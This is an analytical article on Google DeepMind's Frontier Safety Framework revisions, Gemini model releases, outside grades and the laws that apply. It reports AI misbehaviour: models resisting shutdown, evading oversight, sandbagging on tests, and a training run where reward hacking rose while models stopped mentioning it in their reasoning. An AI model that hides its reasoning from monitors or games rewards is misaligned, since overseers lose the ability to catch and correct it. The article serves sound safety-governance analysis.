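The complaint about lateness is well founded, and later scorecards marked Google down for it. Google's only defence was that the model was "experimental", which is hard to say of a product open to hundreds of millions of people. The delay broke the White House promise on any ordinary reading, and it is hard to reconcile with the openness Google promised in Seoul. It did not break the framework, because Google hadn't promised in version 2.0 to publish anything. The letter was a little unfair to mention only a "minimal" card, since Google had published detailed results four months earlier.

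Google did fail to name its outside testers in its update of 28 April, which referred to them as "third party external testers". According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of the reports up to June named them either. The group considered this the clearest violation, because Google had agreed in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved. Google did not identify any of them until August, when it told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the model to the British institute only after the March release. That makes Google's reply to the letter somewhat misleading, since it described the institute's checks as part of the company's "development process".

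### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google handled its next major test of the framework better. On 1 August, four weeks before the letter, it published *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a version of the model that works on several lines of reasoning at once. The model card included the framework results from the start. Google had run the full set of tests because Deep Think was so different from earlier models.

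Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, and Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from inside Google and seven from outside, who worked through what a poorly resourced attacker would need at each stage. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack, but did not reliably get an attacker past every major obstacle.

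Google launched the model with extra safeguards while it kept studying the question. It blocked answers that would materially help with such an attack and limited each person's use of the model. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including weapons specialists, and Google could disable the accounts of people who misused the model. Red teams kept trying to get around these protections. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before launch, and the company said its security already matched RAND level 2.

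This was stricter than version 2.0, which calls for a safety case only when a model has reached a CCL. Google also described RAND level 2 as "required" by the framework, which only recommends it. But Google did not publish the safety case, so outsiders could not check the council's judgment that the safeguards were adequate. The outside testers, whom Google again did not name, had delivered only interim results on CBRN when the model launched.

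## The third version of September 2025, the scorecards and the Gemini 3 launches

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after it launched Deep Think. The new version added manipulation to the list of dangers and extended safety reviews to some models that only Google's staff use. It also loosened the definitions of most danger levels and deleted the sentence about pausing. Journalists mostly reported the additions, while researchers who graded the text marked Google down for the looser wording.

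### The redefined danger levels

Google DeepMind again listed seven critical capability levels (CCLs). It merged the two cyber levels into one and added a level for harmful manipulation, which it called exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. The recommended security levels did not change.

| CCL in version 3.0 | What the model can do | Wording in version 2.0 | Recommended security |
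|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event | RAND level 2 |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Cut the cost of such attacks to a tenth or less (a separate level covered cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations) | RAND level 2 |
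| Harmful manipulation level 1 | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | None | RAND level 2 |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially over historical rates | Can do so, or has done so, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate | RAND level 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Automate all of AI research at a competitive cost | RAND level 4 |
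| Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2 | Understand its situation and act stealthily enough that it might undermine human control, without monitoring (1) or despite it (2) | The same | None given |

Expected harm is a harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model can guide a beginner through most of making a pathogen but can't teach one difficult laboratory technique. Google might have judged under version 2.0 that the model substantially increased the beginner's ability. Under version 3.0, if nearly everyone fails at that technique, the expected harm hardly rises and the model stays below the CCL.

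Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment, and that it still applies safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. The aim is reasonable, but the new definitions are harder for outsiders to check. Under the old ones, people could at least argue about whether a model had cut the cost of an attack to a tenth, but Google gave no figure for "severe".

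Some of the changes made thresholds harder to reach. A model that could double the pace of AI research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, met the acceleration CCL in version 2.0 but does not in version 3.0. Cheap automated attacks on small organisations now count only if they amount to severe harm. Other changes made thresholds easier to reach. Google now measures cyber help against a world without generative AI instead of against the AI tools of 2024, and it added medium-resourced actors to the CBRN level. The wording alone doesn't settle whether the CBRN level became harder to reach overall, but Google's next major launch gave better evidence.

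### Models that resist control

Flynn and colleagues presented version 3.0 as a response to models that might interfere when operators try to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The framework itself doesn't mention shutdown. Most of the new protection comes from the two CCLs for AI research. A model that can do such research will probably be used in Google's own development process, where it could sabotage the systems it helps to build.

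When a model reaches one of these CCLs, Google now requires a safety case before any external release and before any "large scale" internal deployment. The case has to consider misalignment as well as misuse. The safeguards may include monitoring, audits, further training and limits on what the model can access. The requirement for internal deployment partly addresses Stein-Perlman's 2024 complaint that Google had overlooked the use of powerful models inside the company. But Google did not define "large scale", and it does not require a safety case for further development.

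Google meanwhile weakened its older approach to misalignment. In version 2.0 it had called automated monitoring of a model's reasoning "an effective mitigation". In version 3.0 it called this "one possible mitigation" and dropped the control evaluations meant to show whether the monitor worked. It also labelled the instrumental reasoning levels "illustrative only" and gave no explicit criteria for judging when the risk from a model at those levels would be acceptable for release. Google reworked the levels in version 3.1.

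### Testing, release and pausing

In version 2.0 Google said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It now promises a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. It reassesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. The promise about first deployments is easier to check than "regularly", because outsiders can see when Google launches a new model and ask for the results. But for later versions, Google decides what counts as material, mostly from its own benchmark results.

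Google also closed a gap that the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro had exposed. Version 2.0 called for a reviewed safety case only before "general availability". Version 3.0 calls for one before any external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse CCL, so Google can no longer avoid the review by labeling a release experimental.

But Google gave itself more ways to pass the review. It may consider that another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, because releasing Google's model would then add little risk. It may also accept lower security than it recommends if other companies apply the same level to similar models. This reasoning can be sound for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

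Google removed version 2.0's statement that a response plan "may involve" pausing deployment or development, and added nothing equivalent. An unsatisfactory safety case still blocks release. The new criteria also imply that Google shouldn't continue developing a model at a CCL if its security is inadequate, but Google doesn't say that it would stop. But Google also dropped the warning that its adoption of the framework "may depend" on other companies, and promised to review the framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year.

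The press reported little of this. Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, led with shutdown resistance and asked Google what it was doing about manipulation. A representative said Google had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Axios also noted that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of risks earlier that year. iTnews, in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, highlighted manipulation and internal deployments. SiliconANGLE, in *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), followed Google's announcement closely. Neither Axios nor SiliconANGLE mentioned that Google had removed the sentence on pausing.

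### SaferAI's grades

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to do. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". Google revised its framework during the study and was rescored, so its final mark is for version 3.0.

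Google scored 20% and came fifth, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%) and Meta (21%). The median was 18%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The scores are very low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, but they also calculated that a company would score 54%, more than double Google's score, if it adopted the best promises its peers had already made on every criterion.

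Google's highest score was for risk treatment (27%) and its lowest was for governance (12%, against a median of 20%). Stelling and colleagues credited it for being the only company to cover all four risk areas they suggested and for tying RAND security levels to its CCLs. They marked it down because it did not define how much risk it would accept, name who makes the decisions, or promise to publish its test results.

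They also listed five changes since version 2.0 that had lowered Google's marks. Two were the vaguer CCLs and the comparison with competitors. Google had also stopped specifying what evidence it would monitor after release, changed its promise that safety cases "will be updated" to "may be", and replaced the names of its three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". These changes affected only four of the 65 criteria, so they probably didn't change the total much. SaferAI's 2024 ratings can't be used to measure the difference, because they also counted model cards and research papers.

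The comparison is mostly accurate, but it makes one change look newer than it was. Stelling and colleagues wrote that version 2.0 had no provision for using competitors' conduct to justify a release. That is true of releases, but Google DeepMind had already allowed itself to lower its recommended security on similar grounds. They also complained that Google had not clearly justified the changes, and contrasted it with Anthropic, which later dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally but published a long explanation. Google had explained the new CCLs in general terms, but gave no reason for removing the councils' names or weakening the promise on safety cases.

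The main objection to the study is that it grades documents, not conduct. Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company with a vague framework could score below a careless one that writes good promises. They reply that companies ought to write these practices down, and that without independent audits outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Google's record supports both sides. It had not promised to publish test results, yet two months after version 3.0 it published a long report on Gemini 3 Pro. Three months after that, it released the next model with only a summary, which the framework did not prohibit.

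METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also covers twelve companies, including Google, but it describes what their policies share and doesn't grade them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. In the latest edition, from July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Only four of these concern safety frameworks, while the rest cover matters such as which dangerous-capability tests a company ran and how it treats whistleblowers.

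In July 2025, while version 2.0 was in force, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that OpenAI had overtaken Google, whose overall grade was a C-. Google rose to a C in the next edition, which the institute published in December 2025, ten weeks after version 3.0. It received another C in the July 2026 edition, which had an evidence cutoff of 3 June, after the release of version 3.1. OpenAI fell from C+ to C over the same period but still has the higher score (2.28 against 2.01, where a C is worth 2.0). Google's rise can't be attributed entirely to version 3.0, because the index covers much more than frameworks.

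Google also got a C for its framework. The institute listed the coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment as progress, but urged Google to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". It also said it was unclear which body inside Google could halt a release independently of the executives. The charge of backsliding is fair. Google weakened its wording on pausing in both versions 2.0 and 3.0, although it had never promised to pause unconditionally.

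Axios cautioned in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may make all the grades harsher, but it matters less for the ranking or for whether Google's grade changed.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a separate report on its framework tests the same month. This was a clear improvement on the late, thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model reached one alert threshold, for cyberattacks, but no CCL. The table also gives results for the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google tested mainly in Deep Think mode.

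| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but too little detail or novelty to help attackers much | Highly accurate and actionable answers, but still incomplete at critical stages | Neither model |
| Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, and none of 13 new, more realistic ones | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro (no score given) | Both models |
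| Harmful manipulation | More effective than printed arguments, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | About the same as Gemini 3 Pro | Neither model |
| Machine learning R&D | Average score of 1.04, where 1 matches a human expert's solution | Average score of 1.27 | Neither model |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Nearly always solved three awareness challenges that had defeated earlier models, but was inconsistent on others | Neither model |

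The CBRN result suggests that Google had raised its alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the threshold in August, though Google later concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting, but did not reach the threshold. Google explained that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It kept its CBRN safeguards in place, which it described as a precaution.

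Some evidence supported the new calibration. Outside testers found that the model saved time for people with technical training but gave others minimal help, and sometimes hindered them. Google also cited early results, without giving the figures, from a trial in which novices did real laboratory work with the help of AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Gemini 3* (2025) was about missing figures. He wrote that the report repeatedly "hides the football", meaning that it withholds key information or makes it hard to find. He did not think the model posed a frontier safety problem, and he agreed that it was nowhere near automating AI research. He also thought Google was right to treat manipulation as a serious risk, and that its rivals were wrong not to.

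The manipulation study shows what he meant. Google measured 610 people's views before and after they either talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read cards with common arguments. It reported the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that people in each group changed their minds. Gemini 3 Pro's highest ratio was about 3.6. If 1% of the card readers changed their minds, that means about 3.5% of the chatbot users did. If half of the card readers did, about 78% of the chatbot users did. Google did not give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell which is closer. It also said that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not how often. Mowshowitz concluded that the real numbers must be bad, which is possible but doesn't follow from their absence.

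Mowshowitz was also suspicious of the cyber result. He believed that Gemini 3 Pro probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down. The model had solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the old test, so Google needed a harder one. But the new test also became the main evidence that the model was below the CCL, and outsiders could not judge how hard it was because Google had described it but not published it. On CBRN, he worried that Google was relying on the model's lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge and had no good plan for noticing when that changed.

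### Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro

In early 2026 Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without safety results, despite large gains on several benchmarks. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked whether he had missed the safety document. After correcting an earlier statement, Google said that the increase in capability did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them soon. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

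Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, partly defended Google. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computation people spend on each answer, and that anyone willing to build the software could already get better results from existing models than Deep Think offered. He concluded that companies should test every model with large amounts of computation from the start. Mowshowitz replied that working out how to use the computation well is a large part of the difficulty, so a company that does this for ordinary users makes dangerous abilities easier to obtain.

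The upgrade turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google had not yet announced. That weakens Brown's defence, since users were getting more than extra computation. It also makes Google's position hard to reconcile with its promise to reassess any version with a "material increase in performance". Google had run the full tests on the previous Deep Think, even though the rule in version 2.0 was looser.

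Google DeepMind published the results shortly afterwards in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). It had run a full evaluation and found no new alerts. Deep Think mode did not increase the model's cyber abilities, and the model performed considerably worse with it after accounting for the extra computation. The card covers the framework in about two pages and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. Google DeepMind also wrote that it tests models "at a fixed cadence", although version 3.0 does not set a fixed interval.

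Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests, but called a summary "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model and a very poor precedent. Google did not say, for example, where the alert threshold for the research result was. It reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below that threshold, though the model beat the human reference score by 27% on average. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.

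## Version 3.1 of April 2026 and the release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, about two months after the argument over Deep Think. The revision kept the misuse danger levels but recommended stronger security for them. It also added a lower class of danger level, for harm that is significant but not severe, and narrowed the rule on when Google DeepMind must retest an updated model. The hardest case so far came on 13 October, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public although it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical capability levels (CCLs) for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

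### What changed in the text

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Seven CCLs, two of them illustrative levels for misalignment | Five CCLs and two Tracked Capability Levels |
| When Google retests an updated model | If it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Only if Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |
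| Security for the misuse CCLs | RAND level 2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Security for the AI research CCLs | RAND levels 3 and 4 | The same |
| Internal use that needs a review | "Large scale" | "High-risk" |
| Who approves a release | The "appropriate governance function" | The same, with three added sentences on governance |

A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) works like a CCL but requires a lighter response. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and one for stealth and situational awareness. Suppose a model can guide someone with little money through making a gas that would injure the people in one building, but can't help with anything deadlier. Under version 3.0, that model would probably have been below the CBRN CCL, so the framework required no special safeguards. Under version 3.1, it may reach the TCL. Google would then have to build safeguards,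 assess the remaining risk and get internal approval before release, but it wouldn't need a safety case.

Google also set out its process in five steps. It identifies the risks, works out what the model could do without safeguards (the "inherent" risk), applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk (the "residual" risk), and decides whether to accept it. Most of this process already existed in a less orderly form.

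The change to retesting got less attention and is the clearest loosening. The old rule required retesting after any "material increase in performance", which had made the Deep Think release in February hard to defend. The new rule requires it only if Google DeepMind also believes that the increase could "materially undermine" its justification for accepting the risk. This is partly reasonable, since a model that gets much better at translating poetry doesn't need another bioweapons test. But Google now has to judge how dangerous a new version is before deciding whether to test it. It may run lighter tests to help with that judgment, but doesn't promise to.

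Security Level 2+ starts from RAND level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a security team on call around the clock. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, but Google's own level 3 goes beyond 2+, adding measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that every CCL needed at least level 3. Google has moved closer to that position but has not adopted it.

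It's hard to say how much 2+ changes in practice. A DeepMind employee said in 2024 that Google already ran a programme against insider threats, so part of the new standard may describe existing security. Google says only that the measures "may include" its examples, and it kept the option of accepting lower security where other companies do the same.

The rule on internal use improved. It used to cover "large scale" deployments, a term Google never defined. It now covers high-risk deployments, which Google defines as uses that could enable severe threats, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Even a small deployment, such as five engineers using a model to rewrite the company's access controls, would now count.

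### Two readings of the misalignment change

In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment into the machine learning research and development (ML R&D) domain and kept the substance of the first illustrative level as the stealth TCL. That TCL covers models that can evade basic oversight well enough to put human control in doubt.

Comparing the texts supports two opposite readings, neither of which comes from a published critic. In the favourable reading, the framework finally has a working procedure for misalignment. Google promises to periodically assess the risk from any model at this level, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and to add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

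The other reading is that Google demoted the problem. TCLs by definition cover harm that is less than severe, which makes them an odd place for "significantly undermining human control". A model at the stealth TCL needs no safety case and has no recommended security level. Google also removed the old second level, which covered models that could undermine control even while Google monitored them.

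Google would probably answer that misalignment becomes severe when a model can do AI research, and the two research CCLs require a safety case. This requirement covers many of the worst scenarios but not all. A model could help run Google's security systems, which Google lists as a high-risk use, long before it could replace a team of researchers.

The procedure has a second weakness. Google may accept the risk if it considers the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. But a model at this level can, by definition, get around basic oversight, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than that of a model that can't tell when someone is testing it.

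### The review in *Frontier Risk*

The most careful outside review of the new text is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter *Frontier Risk*. The reviewer works at the AI governance research centre GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity. The reviewer called version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement", mainly because TCLs introduce risk management earlier and Security Level 2+ seriously addresses insider threats. The reviewer also liked that Google had kept a single framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a separate document to satisfy regulators.

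The criticisms were mostly about who checks Google. The framework says Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but not when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The governance section of Google's framework mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures, but not who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer also noted that this was the only version Google had published without a press release.

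Google doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" either, though it is the only difference between the CBRN TCL and CCL. The reviewer found the stealth TCL vague too, and thought it was arguably the most important TCL to get right.

The placement of the line between "significant" and "severe" matters a lot, because only models on the "severe" side need a safety case and Security Level 2+. The reviewer didn't make this point.

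### What the law requires

Until 2025 Google could ignore its framework without legal consequences. Two sets of rules have changed that, and in December 2025 METR added both to its comparison of company policies.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers the developers of the largest models and places its strictest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

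Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be around $12 billion for Google's parent company, which took in about $400 billion in 2025.

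The code requires more than Google's framework does on two points where critics have pressed the company. Signatories go ahead with developing a model, as well as releasing it, only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. But they need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that helps to manage the risks, though they send the full version to the EU's AI Office.

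Google seems to have written some of version 3.1 with these rules in mind. Under the code, companies should define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation", and Google's governance section uses almost the same words. Outsiders learn little from that section, perhaps because Google wrote it to meet a legal requirement. The change log is also thin. It lists six changes and gives a reason for only one, the higher security level.

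SB 53 requires Google to keep the promises in its framework, but mostly lets Google decide how strong they are. A company that promises to test every three months breaks the law if it misses a date, but violations are much harder to prove if it promises to test only when it believes a change is material. The law therefore makes the framework's wording more important, and also gives Google's lawyers a reason to keep it loose.

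In their main public complaints against Google, over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, critics cited its voluntary promises and its framework, not either set of rules. The Deep Think release came after SB 53 took effect, but the law would have required a report at launch only if the upgrade counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) said it was "rolling out soon". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that Google at first kept the model from the public. Only selected cyber defenders got access, through the Fairwind Program.

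*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that vetted defenders got the model without its cyber guardrails. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) adds Google's claim that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Someone who maintains such software may need a working attack to test a patch, and that request looks the same as a criminal's. A model that refuses the criminal will often refuse the defender too, so Google vetted users instead of filtering answers. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the vetting and the security of each defender's account.

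Version 3.1 allows a launch like Gemini 4 Argon's. Google may even skip the full capability assessment for a small, private release if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

The public release two weeks later needed a different justification. Under version 3.1, Google can release a model that has reached a misuse CCL if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and the model's weights have Security Level 2+ or other security that Google considers adequate. Google's governance function decides whether the risk is acceptable after reviewing a safety case. In assessing the risk, Google can consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely it is releasing the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and whether a rival's public model offers the same ability with weaker protection.

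The rules don't quite cover Argon's position, though, because they address models that have reached a CCL and models that haven't, but not models that might have. Google had faced this problem with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025, and launched that model with extra safeguards and a reviewed safety case. That is the sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it means that once tests can no longer rule out danger, safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

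Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reflects that shift. It has separate sections on how well the cyber and CBRN safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and sections on independent external testing for all three misuse domains. Google assessed the model against the CBRN TCL as well as the CCL, and considered whether it might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. On AI research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although some parts of the work had begun to be automated, with people still involved.

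The timing was also much better than with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published a post on Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on the day of the public release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the same date for the latest update to Argon's card.

Few outsiders seem to have published detailed readings of the report by early December. The press mostly covered the restricted launch, and the latest AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted a result that bears directly on the stealth TCL. It came from Google's analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's visible reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task, rose by 26%, while words about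 hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure was probably the cause. Google lists monitoring a model's reasoning as one of its safeguards for the stealth TCL, along with auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can do. Monitoring will catch less if training teaches a model to leave incriminating details out of its reasoning. Mowshowitz had warned of something similar in 2025. Google deserves credit for publishing the numbers, though a small experiment can't show the extent of the effect in Argon itself.

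### What outsiders can check in a safety case

Google did publish one safety case in enough detail for outsiders to examine closely. In it, Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One of them works at SaferAI, which had graded Google's framework the year before.

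Google argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. According to Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and Google's decision to release the tests publicly, but they criticized the claim that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm.

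Google had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, with no case studies or formal analysis. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a check that failed.

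The CrowdStrike example is a good one. The Knight Capital example is weaker because it falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. A saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, also has something to hide and may need stealth to strike twice. But a model that has to get only one bad change past code review doesn't need to be among the world's best deceivers, which is enough to damage Google's premise. The stealth TCL is built on the same two abilities, so the objection applies there too.

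The reviewers could do all this from the published text, because anyone can check its logic and cited evidence. They had much more trouble establishing facts about Google. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm, because Google's safety case didn't contain one. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, which teams inside Google would use it, or what oversight those teams had. Google hadn't published the underlying hazard analysis, if there was one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases more broadly for neglecting methods that other safety-critical industries already use.

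Barrett and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research.
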